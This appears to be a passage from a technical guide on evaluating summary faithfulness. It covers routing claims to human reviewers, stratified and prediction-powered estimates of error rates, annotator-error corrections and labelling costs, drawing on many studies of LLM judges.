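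The order matters even more if evaluators will use the labels to score an LLM. On a subjective labelling task, Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against labels from people who had worked alone, and its average F1 score was 0.47. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions first. Annotators also took longer with the suggestions, spending 66 to 79 seconds on each quote instead of 54, partly because they had to rate the suggestions too.

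Some recent projects have annotators start without seeing a model's judgments. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labelled what short texts reveal about their speakers, showed model outputs only after annotators had made their first judgments. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) highlighted the quarter of source sentences most similar to each claim and did not show annotators any LLM labels in advance. In difficult cases, annotators could consult at least three LLMs before making their own decision.

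## Choosing which claims people should check

A large evaluation produces more claims than people can check, so most automatic verdicts must go unreviewed. Evaluators have an automatic checker score every claim, then set a rule for which ones people must judge.

Suppose that a set of summaries contains 1,000 claims, that the source does not support 80 of them, and that people have time to check 150. If the evaluators picked 150 claims at random, they would get 12 of the errors on average. A good rule does much better, as in this invented example:

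| | Claims | Errors | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to people | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| Left to the checker | 850 | 20 | 2.4% |
| Total | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |

The rule sends people five times as many errors as a random choice would. It also misses 20 errors that the checker passed with confidence, so nobody will review them. Every routing rule misses some errors, and different rules tend to miss different kinds.

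### Low confidence

The simplest rule is to send people the claims the checker is least confident about. Jain and colleagues tested this rule on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. Their AI rater researched each sentence 50 times and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict. People's ratings replaced the AI's on the 280 sentences where confidence was 0.62 or lower, about 15 percent of the total.

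| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 | Accuracy on the 280 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people rating the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% | 84.5% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the sentences that were hard for it, which is why the split helped. If their accuracy had fallen as steeply as the AI's on those sentences, sending the sentences to people would have made the results worse. Some of the improvement in the last row may come from practice, since the same pool of people gave those ratings later.

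The gain is small because the AI was confident in many of its mistakes. The accuracy figures imply that it made about 236 mistakes, but only 111 of them were among the 280 sentences. Nobody rechecked the other 125. Jain and colleagues picked the 0.62 threshold because it was among the best on these same sentences, so the gain could be a little smaller on new sentences.

Newer and more accurate judges can also be confident when they are wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 with JEV, a cheap decision model, mostly on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-6 was more accurate, but its confidence was a worse guide to its mistakes. It had a confidence of 0.9 or more in 25 to 41 percent of its mistakes on this task, compared with 12 to 21 percent for JEV. JEV's confidence was also less informative when the wrong response was the more elaborately written one,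 which is a concern for summaries, where errors are usually fluent.

In a faithfulness evaluation, uncertain claims could go to a stronger model first, and then to people only if that model is also uncertain. Li, Miao and colleagues sent the cases where JEV was uncertain, 31 percent of 1,610 pairs of responses, to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41 percent as much.

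### Setting the confidence threshold

A judge that reports 90 percent confidence is not necessarily right 90 percent of the time, so evaluators need human labels to set the threshold. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, give a method that guarantees a chosen rate of agreement with people on the verdicts that stand. They tested it on preferences, including which of two summaries of a Reddit post people liked better. The steps are:

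1. Collect human labels for a random sample of items (500 in the Reddit test), and run the judge on the same items to get its verdicts and confidence scores.
2. Choose the highest acceptable rate of disagreement, such as 10 percent, and the acceptable risk δ of exceeding it, which was also 10 percent in their tests.
3. Start with a very strict threshold. Count the *n* labelled items that clear it and the *k* items among them on which the judge and the human label differ.
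4. Calculate an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement, which is the largest *R* for which *P*(Binomial(*n*, *R*) ≤ *k*) ≥ δ.
5. If the bound is within the limit, lower the threshold and repeat steps 3 and 4. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.
6. Let the judge's verdict stand on new items that clear this threshold, and escalate the others.

Suppose 100 labelled items clear a threshold and the judge disagrees with people on six of them. The observed disagreement rate is 6 percent, but if the true rate were 10 percent, six or fewer disagreements would still occur about 12 percent of the time. That is more than the accepted risk, so the threshold fails. With five disagreements the threshold passes, because five or fewer would occur only about 6 percent of the time.

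This margin makes a large difference. Jung and colleagues repeated the Reddit test 1,000 times with different random samples and a target of 90 percent agreement. Their method met the target in 90.8 percent of the runs and accepted the automatic verdicts on 55.7 percent of the pairs. With GPT-4 as the only judge and a threshold based on the observed rate alone, 47.5 percent of the runs met the target. Li, Miao and colleagues found that, with about 100 labels, using a cautious bound cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45 percent to about 5 percent.

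A better confidence score lets people accept more of an automatic judge's verdicts without checking them. Jung and colleagues prompted the judge five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaged the probabilities. For GPT-4 on the Reddit summaries, this reduced the average gap between its confidence and its agreement with people from 0.20 to 0.04. In a separate test on chatbot answers, people also disagreed with each other more on the items where the method withheld a verdict, so low confidence partly reflected real differences of opinion.

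For faithfulness, though, a guarantee of overall agreement has the same weakness as plain accuracy. A program that passed all 1,000 claims in the example would be right on 92 percent of them and meet a 90 percent target.

Evaluators can avoid this by applying the method only to passed claims and setting a much lower limit on the share that may be wrong, such as 2 percent. At the same 10 percent risk, this requires at least 114 labelled claims above the threshold, even if none of them is wrong.

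The guarantee also assumes that new items resemble the labelled ones. The guarantee still held when Jung and colleagues calibrated on some chatbots' answers and tested on those of others. Switching from council minutes to clinical notes would be a bigger change, and it would be safest to collect new labels.

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends this approach to more than two options. The judge first produces a shortlist that is highly likely to contain the answer people would choose. The system then either certifies one answer from the list or escalates the decision. An annotator who receives an escalated claim would know which labels the judge had shortlisted.

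### Disagreement among checkers

Another rule is to run several automatic checkers and send people the claims on which the checkers disagree. Atasoy and colleagues selected summaries for review this way. The rule fails when all the checkers make the same mistake about a claim, because they agree and the claim is not sent for review.

Suppose two checkers each get 10 percent of claims wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on only 1 percent of claims, and people will see nearly all the other mistakes. If the mistakes have a correlation of 0.48, both will be wrong on about 5.3 percent of claims, so more than half of each checker's mistakes will escape review.

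A correlation that high is realistic. In September 2026, Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 LLM judges on three language inference tasks, which use short texts and not summaries. Measured by their mistakes, the 32 judges were worth only about two independent votes (1.97 to 2.23, depending on the task). A standard formula shows how this can happen. If *k* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their mistakes, then

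effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

When the correlation between judges (ρ) is 0.48, three judges are equivalent to 1.5 independent votes and 32 judges to 2.0. Adding more judges cannot raise this above 2.1.

Li, Yu and Li also compared how the LLM judges split on each item with how a large group of people split. The panel came about as close to the human split as two to four randomly chosen people would. A divided panel of LLMs is therefore a poor substitute for a group of readers for finding out whether a claim has more than one defensible label.

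Adding cheap judges may not expose confident mistakes either. Rao and Callison-Burch, cited by Li, Miao and colleagues, found that three low-priced LLM judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors.

Choosing less similar judges makes a panel somewhat more accurate. Li, Yu and Li replaced up to two members in panels of five or seven and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate individually, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. The change helped because the strong judges had been making too many of the same mistakes.

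People can also agree on a wrong answer. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, used disagreement to decide how many annotators should judge each sentence of an answer to a question. In the first round, they assigned two annotators to each sentence, added two more if the first two disagreed, and added a final two if there was still no clear majority. At the end of training, individual annotators were right about 77 percent of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89 percent of the time. About one in nine of the agreed labels was wrong, and the first-round rule would not have sent any of those to a third annotator.

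### Predicting where the machine will fail

Evaluators can use a second program to predict an automatic checker's mistakes, instead of relying on the checker's own confidence. In *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation*, Zhang and Bansal (2021) did this when evaluating coverage, which is how much of a human-written reference summary's content a new summary includes. They tested whether people could do only the part of the work that a machine does badly, but they did not measure faithfulness.

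Zhang and Bansal started from an evaluation method in which people break the reference summary into single facts, called content units, and then check which of these appear in the new summary. They used an entailment model for the second step and looked for a way to automate part of the first. Their program built its units around verbs, so it handled descriptive phrases badly. People extracted five units from one sentence about the Dutch midfielder Wesley Sneijder joining the French club Nice on a free transfer, while the program extracted two.

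They then trained a small model to predict, from a sentence's length and grammar, how closely the program's units would match human ones. They kept the human units only for the half of the sentences with the lowest predicted match. The table shows how well the resulting scores correlated with fully human scores when comparing summaries of the same text.

| Dataset | Human units for every sentence | Human units for the hardest half | No human units |
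|---|---|---|---|
| TAC 2008 (news) | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| TAC 2009 (news) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| XSum | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

On the first three datasets, half the human work gave almost the full benefit. The loss was larger on XSum, whose one-sentence summaries contain so many details that the program also did badly on many of the sentences left to it. Choosing sentences at random worked less well than choosing them by the predictions, and sometimes worse than using no human units at all.

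Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a model to predict when an LLM is wrong about whether online content breaks a platform's rules. The predictor's inputs included the probability of each possible verdict and the confidence the LLM stated in words. This combination balanced accuracy and cost better than any single uncertainty measure they compared it with.

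A predictor like this needs examples of known mistakes, and a good checker makes few. In one of the datasets, the LLMs were wrong on 10 to 20 percent of the 1,500 items, or at most about 300. The predictor is also likely to work best on mistakes that resemble those in its training data. If the people who labelled that data overlooked a certain kind of error, the predictor will learn to treat verdicts with that error as reliable.

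A second LLM can choose which labels people should check, without being trained for it. In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o labelled images and short texts, and another model estimated the probability that each label was wrong. People then reviewed the labels most likely to be wrong, up to a fixed budget. A different model was usually better than GPT-4o at finding GPT-4o's mistakes, though GPT-4o came close. Lin and colleagues recommend testing several models on a small set of human-labelled examples, then using the best to label the data and the second best to look for errors.

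They judged the results by training small models on the corrected labels. For sorting tweets by emotion, accuracy was 81.8 percent with human labels only, 79.0 percent with GPT-4o's labels only, and 81.4 percent when people had reviewed 18 percent of GPT-4o's labels. For detecting irony, the figures were 70.2, 60.7 and 68.5 percent, with people reviewing about a third of GPT-4o's labels in the last case.

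These budgets matched GPT-4o's actual error rate on each dataset, which evaluators would not normally know. The results do not show how many wrong labels people found. Lin and colleagues list summarization among the tasks they did not test.

Lin and colleagues also compared ways of using the critic's estimates to choose which labels people review. One was to review every label whose estimated probability of being wrong was above a threshold. Another gave each label a chance of review in proportion to that probability. The threshold was much better for training models, because their training method gives extra weight to examples that had a small chance of selection, and a few of these can distort the result. But a strict threshold is a serious problem for measuring errors, because people never review the claims below it and so can't discover the mistakes that the critic confidently missed.

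### Claim type and potential harm

Evaluators may know in advance that some claims need human checking whatever the automatic checker's score, such as claims that depend on outside knowledge or allow several readings. When Ding and colleagues used automatic checks to find labels that might be wrong, they left out sentences marked Ambiguous or Out-Dependent. A disagreement between an annotator and a model is weak evidence of a mistake when the sentence has more than one defensible label.

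Who gets a claim should also depend on why it is difficult. Bachar and colleagues let their LLM answer "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition" instead of yes or no. They propose sending the first kind of case to senior reviewers and using the second to improve the rules. In the bridge example, the claim about the engineer raises a problem of definition. If 40 claims raise the same question about inference, it makes more sense to settle it once in the instructions than to ask for 40 opinions.

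This rule is weak because a program usually has to recognise the type of claim. A simple search can find every claim with a date or a drug dose, but the models that Ding and colleagues tested missed most Out-Dependent sentences. Those claims would never reach the person supposed to look up the missing fact.

Routing by potential harm has a different limitation, because important claims aren't necessarily likely to be wrong. If high-harm claims in the 1,000-claim example were no more error-prone than the rest, checking 150 of them would find 12 errors on average, the same as checking 150 at random. Routing by harm could still be the right choice for clinical notes. To account for both harm and likelihood of error, evaluators can multiply the estimated chance of error by a harm rating such as the one in *VetScore*. A claim with a 5 percent chance of error and a harm rating of 5 would then rank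 just above one with a 20 percent chance and a rating of 1.

### Separate rules for passed and flagged claims

A checker's "supported" verdicts can be much more reliable than its "unsupported" ones. In the October 2026 audit in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, people confirmed 97 percent of "supported" verdicts but only 65 percent of "unsupported" ones. At those rates, a person reviewing 100 "unsupported" verdicts would overturn about 35, compared with about three in 100 "supported" verdicts.

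It therefore makes sense to have people review every flagged claim if there are few enough of them. Reviewing every passed claim would be a poor use of time, but it would be a mistake to ignore them all, because if the checker passes 900 claims for every 100 it flags, those 900 still contain 27 errors. Evaluators can use a rule to pick out the doubtful passed claims for review, then check a random sample of the rest.

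The difference between the verdicts plausibly arises because the checker, VeriScore, looks for support in ten web search results. Finding support is good evidence for a claim, but finding none may only mean that the search missed the right page. The same goes for a faithfulness checker that reads only selected passages.

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) reports a similar imbalance for a different task, translating mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Translations that the automatic test accepted were almost always faithful, but people also judged 16 of 74 rejected translations (22 percent) to be faithful.

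Evaluators should not apply the exact figures from the October audit to other checkers. The figures cover only the 203 claims on which the two annotators, who also wrote the paper, gave the same label, and these were probably the easier ones. Claims that the evidence could not settle counted as unsupported. When the same verifier used Wikipedia articles as evidence instead of web searches, people confirmed 76 percent of its "supported" verdicts and 78 percent of its "unsupported" ones, so the imbalance disappeared. Evaluators need to measure how often people confirm each kind of verdict with their own checker and sources before deciding which claims people should check.

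### Why selected claims do not give an error rate

Any rule that is good at finding errors makes the reviewed claims unrepresentative. In the 1,000-claim example, 40 percent of the reviewed claims were wrong, five times the error rate across all the claims.

The hallucination rate in a test set depends partly on how researchers chose its material. For TRIVIA+, a question-answering benchmark, Chen and colleagues wanted plenty of hallucinations for their annotators to label. They kept questions on which one large model's answer shared very few words with the reference answer, then collected two other models' answers to the same questions. About 35 percent of the 3,224 answers in the finished set contain hallucinations. This high rate is useful for testing checkers, but it does not show how often these models hallucinate in normal use. The high rates in *FaithBench* likewise reflect its choice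 of difficult material.

Choosing answers with little word overlap could also have favoured blatant errors over subtle ones, such as a single changed number. Chen and colleagues tested for this by comparing answers with different amounts of overlap. Checkers did about equally well on all of them, but the comparison could not include the questions already filtered out.

Counting only the errors that people find understates the error rate. Suppose reviewers catch all 60 errors among the 150 claims they see. If the evaluators treat the other 850 claims as correct, they will report 60 errors in 1,000 claims, or 6 percent, when the true rate is 8 percent. The missing two points are the 20 confident mistakes among the claims that nobody read. To estimate how many such mistakes there are, evaluators need to audit a sample of those claims.

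## Estimating the overall error rate from partly labelled claims

People check some kinds of claim much more often than others, so evaluators need a formula to weight each label correctly in the overall error rate.

### The audit calculation

In the 1,000-claim example, people reviewed 150 doubtful claims and found 60 errors, and the checker passed the other 850. Suppose the evaluators now draw 100 of those 850 at random, have people label them, and find 2 errors. Two percent of 850 is 17, so the estimate for the whole collection is

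(60 + 850 × 0.02) / 1,000 = 7.7 percent.

That is much closer to the true 8 percent than the 6 percent from the first review alone. Dividing all 62 known errors by the 250 labelled claims would give 24.8 percent.

The estimate depends partly on which claims the evaluators happen to draw for the audit. Each error they find adds 0.85 percentage points, so the estimate would be 6 percent with no errors and 8.55 percent with three. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples they could have drawn is exactly the true rate, 8 percent. Its standard error, a measure of how far a single estimate typically falls from the true rate, is about 1.2 points. An estimate from 250 claims drawn at random from the full 1,000 would have a standard error of about 1.5 points.

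The usual confidence interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) is unreliable when the audit finds so few errors. Calculated from the sample, it runs from 5.5 to 9.9 percent, but people have already found 62 errors, so the rate cannot be below 6.2 percent. An exact binomial interval for 2 errors in 100 gives an overall rate between 6.2 and 12.0 percent.

The 100 claims must be drawn at random from the 850 for the evaluators to assume that each error they find represents 8.5 errors among the 850.

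### Weighting the groups

The same calculation works for any number of groups. Statisticians call it the stratified mean:

estimate = Σ (*N*ₕ / *N*) × *y*ₕ

Here *h* stands for one stratum, *N*ₕ is the number of claims in it, *N* is the total number of claims, and *y*ₕ is the share of the labelled claims in that stratum that people judged wrong. For the two strata in the example, the estimate is 0.15 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.02 = 0.077. The automatic scores only determine which stratum a claim belongs to, so a poor checker makes the strata less useful but does not bias the estimate.

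The standard error is the square root of

Σ (*N*ₕ / *N*)² × *S*ₕ² × (1/*n*ₕ − 1/*N*ₕ),

where *n*ₕ is the number of labels in the stratum and *S*ₕ² is the variance of the human labels there. For yes/no labels with an error rate of *r*, the variance is about *r*(1 − *r*). It is largest when half the claims are wrong and zero when all of them have the same label. The table applies this formula to four ways of using 250 labels in the example.

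| How people use 250 labels | Doubtful claims labelled | Passed claims labelled | Errors found, on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | about 38 | about 212 | 20 | 1.5 points |
| In proportion to the size of each group | 38 | 212 | 20 | 1.3 points |
| In proportion to size × *S*ₕ | 91 | 159 | 40 | 1.0 points |
| All the doubtful claims, then an audit | 150 | 100 | 62 | 1.2 points |

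Reviewing every doubtful claim finds the most errors, but the third split measures the error rate more precisely. The third split leaves 59 doubtful claims unread, with about 24 errors among them, so it would be a bad choice for evaluators who want to correct the summaries. It also requires knowing each group's error rate beforehand, which evaluators can only guess from the automatic scores.

### Correcting the automatic score

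Sometimes each claim has its own chance of going to a person, depending on its score. Evaluators can then average this quantity over all the claims:

*G* + (*H* − *G*) × *I*/*p*

*G* is the automatic score, from 0 for "surely supported" to 1 for "surely wrong". *H* is the human label, 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. *I* is 1 if a person labelled the claim and 0 if not, and *p* is the chance that a person would label it. An unlabelled claim counts as *G*, so the formula does not use its missing *H*.

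In the example, *p* is 1 for the 150 doubtful claims, so each counts as its human label, and their sum is 60. Suppose *G* is 0 for the 850 passed claims. Each had a 100 in 850 chance of selection for the audit, so each of the two errors found there counts as 850/100 = 8.5, and all the other passed claims count as 0. The total is 60 + 17 = 77, which is again 7.7 percent of the 1,000 claims.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the automatic score is, because *I* equals *p* on average, so *I*/*p* averages 1 and the expression averages *G* + (*H* − *G*) = *H*. A good score keeps *G* close to *H*, which reduces the standard error.

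The score helps only if it varies with the errors. If *G* were 0.03 for every passed claim instead of 0, the estimate would still be 7.7 percent, because the correction from the labelled claims would subtract the amount added. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested whether it helps to keep an LLM's probabilities instead of rounding them to a single category. They used three social-science text datasets and three models, including Claude Sonnet 5. When human labels were used to correct the scores, keeping the probabilities reduced the error of the final estimates in all nine comparisons, by 3 to 21 percent. They estimated differences between groups of texts, not error rates, but used the same formula.

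### Where the method comes from

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) applied this idea to generated text in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. They collected about 10,000 human judgments of the language quality of news summaries and the correctness of answers to questions. Before averaging the judgments, they subtracted a scaled version of the automatic score from each one. This technique, called a control variate, removes the variation that the score can explain.

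They proved that no unbiased method using the same score could do better in general, but it reduced the number of judgments needed by only 7 to 13 percent. The saving depends on two numbers:

labels needed without the score / labels needed with it = (1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

The correlation between the automatic score and the average human judgment is ρ. The other number, γ, is how much annotators vary on the same item relative to how much the items vary. For overall quality ratings of summaries, γ was 1.00, so even a perfect automatic score could only halve the number of human judgments needed. When people edited the summaries instead of rating them, γ was 0.36, and a perfect score could have cut the number by nearly three-quarters.

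Most of the scores in that study measured word overlap. LLM judges may do better, but they cannot remove the limit set by noisy annotators.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed a more general version for scientific data in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). To estimate an average, they take the mean automatic score over a large unlabelled set and subtract the mean amount by which the score was too high on a small labelled set. This is the *G* and *H* formula with the same *p* for every item. They acknowledge that survey statisticians already knew this calculation as the difference estimator. They added confidence intervals that need no assumptions about the model's accuracy, and also covered medians and regression.

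*Prediction-Powered Inference* requires the model's predictions to be independent of the labelled data, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) also stresses this condition. An evaluator who adjusts a checker's prompt until its verdicts match the audit labels can't safely use those same labels to correct it. The adjusted checker would look more accurate on the labelled claims than on the rest, so the correction would be too small.

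*PPI++* (2023) added a weight on the automatic score, chosen from the data, so that a useless score has little effect. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) combined the correction with strata. Its faithfulness test used 2,727 summaries by one system, which people had rated for whether the source supported everything in them. Stratifying improved on *PPI++* for these summaries, though by less than on most of the other datasets. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) also found that strata narrowed the intervals on this kind of rating.

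Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, let *p* differ between items. They showed that the best *p* is proportional to the expected size of the model's error, so people should label more of the items where the model is likely to be wrong. In practice, they use the model's uncertainty to set *p*. On survey, census and protein data, this saved, in the best case, over 80 percent of the labels that a method without machine learning would need.

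### Why *p* must never be zero

The correction never applies to a claim that has no chance of selection, so that claim always contributes *G*, whatever label a person would have given it. A rule that set *p* = 0 for all 850 passed claims would reproduce the 6 percent estimate, and labelling more of the doubtful claims would not help.

A very small *p* is allowed but risky. If people select claims independently, the variance of the estimate is

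(1/*N*²) Σ (*H* − *G*)² × (1/*p* − 1).

An error that the checker scored as 0 adds 7.5 to the sum if its chance of selection is 100 in 850. If its chance is 1 in 100, it adds 99, about as much as 13 errors with the higher chance. At 1 in 100, the error counts as 100 errors if it is selected, which raises the estimate by 10 points, and as none if it is not.

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) gives an example of this with real survey data. The task was to estimate a presidential candidate's approval rating, using a model trained on too few examples for its uncertainty scores to be reliable. Choosing people by those scores gave a less precise estimate than choosing them at random. The paper's method makes the selection probabilities more equal when the uncertainty scores are poor. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference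 via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses the same weakness by learning from data how uncertainty should affect selection.

Evaluators can also set a minimum chance of selection directly by spreading part of the labelling budget evenly across the claims. Zrnic and Candès spread half of the budget this way by default when they select items one at a time. If the evaluators in the example did the same with half of their 100 audit labels, every passed claim would have at least a 5.9 percent chance of selection, and no error found could count as more than 17 errors.

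Pinterest does something similar to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily sample that favours widely viewed and high-risk items. Pinterest adds a small constant to every risk score so that any item can be sampled, including new ones that have no score yet.

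### Testing whether the extra steps help

Evaluators can use automatic scores to form strata, correct the estimate, or decide where to use more labels. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues tested in October 2026 how much each use adds to the others. They hid the labels in data that people had already fully labelled and revealed only those each method selected, so they could compare every estimate with the true average.

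Three of their datasets record which of two chatbot responses people preferred: AlpacaFarm (648 pairs), Chatbot Arena (2,870) and HelpSteer3 (2,017). The fourth, AttributedQA, is closer to faithfulness because its labels record whether the cited evidence supports each answer. It has 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems. In the main tests, people labelled a quarter of the items.

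Liu and colleagues used a simple reference design that sorts items into ten strata by automatic score, samples each stratum in proportion to its size, and calculates the stratified mean. Without the strata, the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) was 7 to 62 percent higher on the preference data and 1.5 to 3 times as high for most of the AttributedQA systems.

Correcting the stratified estimate for the scores helped very little. A linear correction reduced the squared error by a further 1.00 to 5.27 percent, even with the best possible weights on the scores, which the researchers could calculate only because they had all the labels. Weights estimated from the sampled labels often gave no improvement. Without strata, a similar correction had reduced the error on the preference data by 5 to 38 percent. Sorting claims by score and correcting for the score use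 mostly the same information, as in the example, where the constant score of 0.03 cancelled out.

Uneven sampling made a larger difference. Liu and colleagues assigned more labels to strata where the scores predicted more varied human labels. This reduced the squared error for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, with effects across all 19 ranging from a 49.5 percent reduction to a 71.7 percent increase.

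The largest reduction was for a system whose five lowest-scoring strata contained no variation, so the rule moved labels that would have been wasted there to other strata. The largest increase came from overconfidence in one system's top stratum, where the scores were almost 1 but the evidence supported only 77 percent of the answers. The rule cut that stratum from 25 labels to 5, although it needed more labels than most strata. A faithfulness checker that gives high scores to claims with subtle errors would cause the same problem.

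Active methods, which choose items individually, often did worse than the simple design. The method of Li, Zrnic and Candès had a lower squared error than the same method with random selection for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat the simple design for only 4. A version of the method of Zrnic and Candès beat the simple design for 7. Comparing an active method only with random sampling can therefore overstate its usefulness, because evaluators who have the scores could also use them to form strata.

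On AttributedQA, a compromise that distributed about a fifth of the labels in proportion to stratum size and the rest according to the scores did better, reducing the squared error for 17 of the 19 systems. On the preference data, the gains were mostly negligible.

### Intervals that are too narrow

Liu and colleagues also tried using the first fifth of the labels to decide where to use the rest. The best version averaged the resulting quotas with the score-based ones. It had a lower squared error than the compromise for 17 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, but for only one of the eight combinations of preference data and judge. Its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the system.

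One reason is that the first labels in a stratum affect how much weight they get. If they happen to vary little, the rule assigns few further labels to that stratum, and the misleading first ones make up most of its average. The other reason is that uncertainty is often underestimated in small samples. With a different, unbiased way of combining the labels, the estimated variance was right on average but typically only 55 to 75 percent of the true value, and the intervals still failed too often.

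The audit of 100 passed claims has the second problem even though its size is fixed in advance. About 8 percent of such audits would find no errors. The usual formula would then give an error rate of 6 percent with a standard error of zero, so an exact interval is safer.

Liu and colleagues recommend that evaluators who have scores but no relevant past labels start with the simple design. They suggest fixing five to ten strata before labelling begins, and using fewer when the labelling budget is small. With 100 labels on HelpSteer3, ten strata in each of the four task groups left 30 of the 40 strata with only two labels each. Using five strata per group gave a lower squared error.

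This advice is sensible, but none of the data were summaries, and many evaluations cannot label a quarter of their items. The design is also meant to measure an average, so it finds fewer individual errors. In the 1,000-claim example, it would find about 20, compared with 62 for a full review of the doubtful claims followed by an audit.

An unbiased estimate can also be too noisy to be useful when labels are very scarce. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) accept some bias to get closer to the true value on average. They have people label a subset on which several LLM judges agree with one another about as much as they do on the full set. This reduced the average estimation error by 18.7 percent compared with random selection. However, they were estimating how well a judge agrees with people, so it is unclear whether the method would work for an error rate.

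### Correcting for annotator error

All these methods estimate the error rate that annotators would report if they labelled every claim. This is the true error rate only if annotators make no mistakes, but in Cecil and Freedman's medical study, a typical annotator found about a fifth of the known errors.

If annotators have a recall of *r* and wrongly flag a share *f* of the supported claims, then

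reported rate = *r* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 and familiar from medical testing:

true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Suppose that the annotators in the example have a recall of 70 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, so that some of their 62 flags may be mistakes and some errors went unnoticed. The corrected rate is (0.077 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.01) = 9.7 percent. Other assumptions give quite different results:

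| Recall | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.4% | 13.7% | 11.9% |
| 70% | 11.0% | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| 90% | 8.6% | 7.5% | 6.5% |

Small changes in the false-alarm rate matter because most claims are supported. Dobi and colleagues give an extreme case from content moderation, where an LLM does the labelling. If 0.1 percent of content breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, about half of its flags are wrong. In the claim-checking example, a 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce about one false flag in an audit of 100 claims, and the estimate would count it as 8.5 errors.

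The correction also makes the estimate less precise. Dividing by 0.69 raises the standard error from about 1.2 to 1.8 points, even if the evaluators know *r* and *f* exactly. Usually they have to estimate both. If the 70 percent came from annotators finding 35 of 50 known errors, the recall could plausibly be between 57 and 83 percent, and the corrected rate between about 8 and 12 percent. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) included this kind of uncertainty when comparing chatbot answers under different conditions. The resulting interval for the difference included zero, so the corrected figures could not show that the conditions differed.

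The formula also has a lower limit, because the corrected rate is negative if the reported rate is below *f*. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the formula to correct an automatic judge of whether two review comments were similar, replaced negative results with zero. A corrected rate of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. In one batch of conversations described in *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic judge flagged nothing, while people confirmed 23 defects that no correction could have recovered from the judge's output.

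A single value for recall may also be wrong for part of the collection. Annotators probably notice errors in doubtful claims more easily than subtle errors that a checker passes with confidence. If their recall were 70 percent on the 150 doubtful claims but only 30 percent on the 850 passed ones, and the false alarm rate were still 1 percent, the corrected rate would be 11.4 percent instead of 9.7. Dobi and colleagues therefore measure both error rates on random subsamples of the content they are evaluating, rather than on a separate test set chosen for convenience.

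If adjudicators can review a random subset of the same claims, including ones that annotators passed, evaluators may not need to estimate *r* and *f*. They can instead use the annotator's label as *G* and the adjudicator's ruling as *H* in the earlier formula. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches for correcting LLM judges and proved that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference gives a more precise estimate than the Rogan–Gladen formula. The mathematics is the same when the imperfect judge is a person, but the result is only as accurate as the adjudicators.

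## What human judgments cost and how to spend a fixed budget

The formulas for an error rate take the number of human labels as given, but evaluators usually start with a budget. They have to decide how many documents to use, how many claims to check in each, how many people should judge each claim, and how much to leave to an automatic checker.

### The price of one judgment

Published prices differ by a factor of about forty. In October 2026, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues reported in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* that 1,952 claims from chatbot answers in Japanese cost about $7.50 each to check. Their annotators judged factuality, checking the claims against web pages. At the low end, Krishna and colleagues paid freelancers $15 to $20 an hour, and the median clause in their timing experiment on stories took 41.4 seconds without highlights, which works out to 17 to 23 cents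 a clause.

| | Claims against web pages | Clauses against a story |
|---|---|---|
| Time per judgment | 3 minutes | 41 seconds |
| Cost per hour of work | about $50 | $15–20 |
| Cost per judgment | $2.50 | $0.17–0.23 |
| Judgments included in the price | 3 | 1 |
| Price per claim | $7.50 | $0.17–0.23 |

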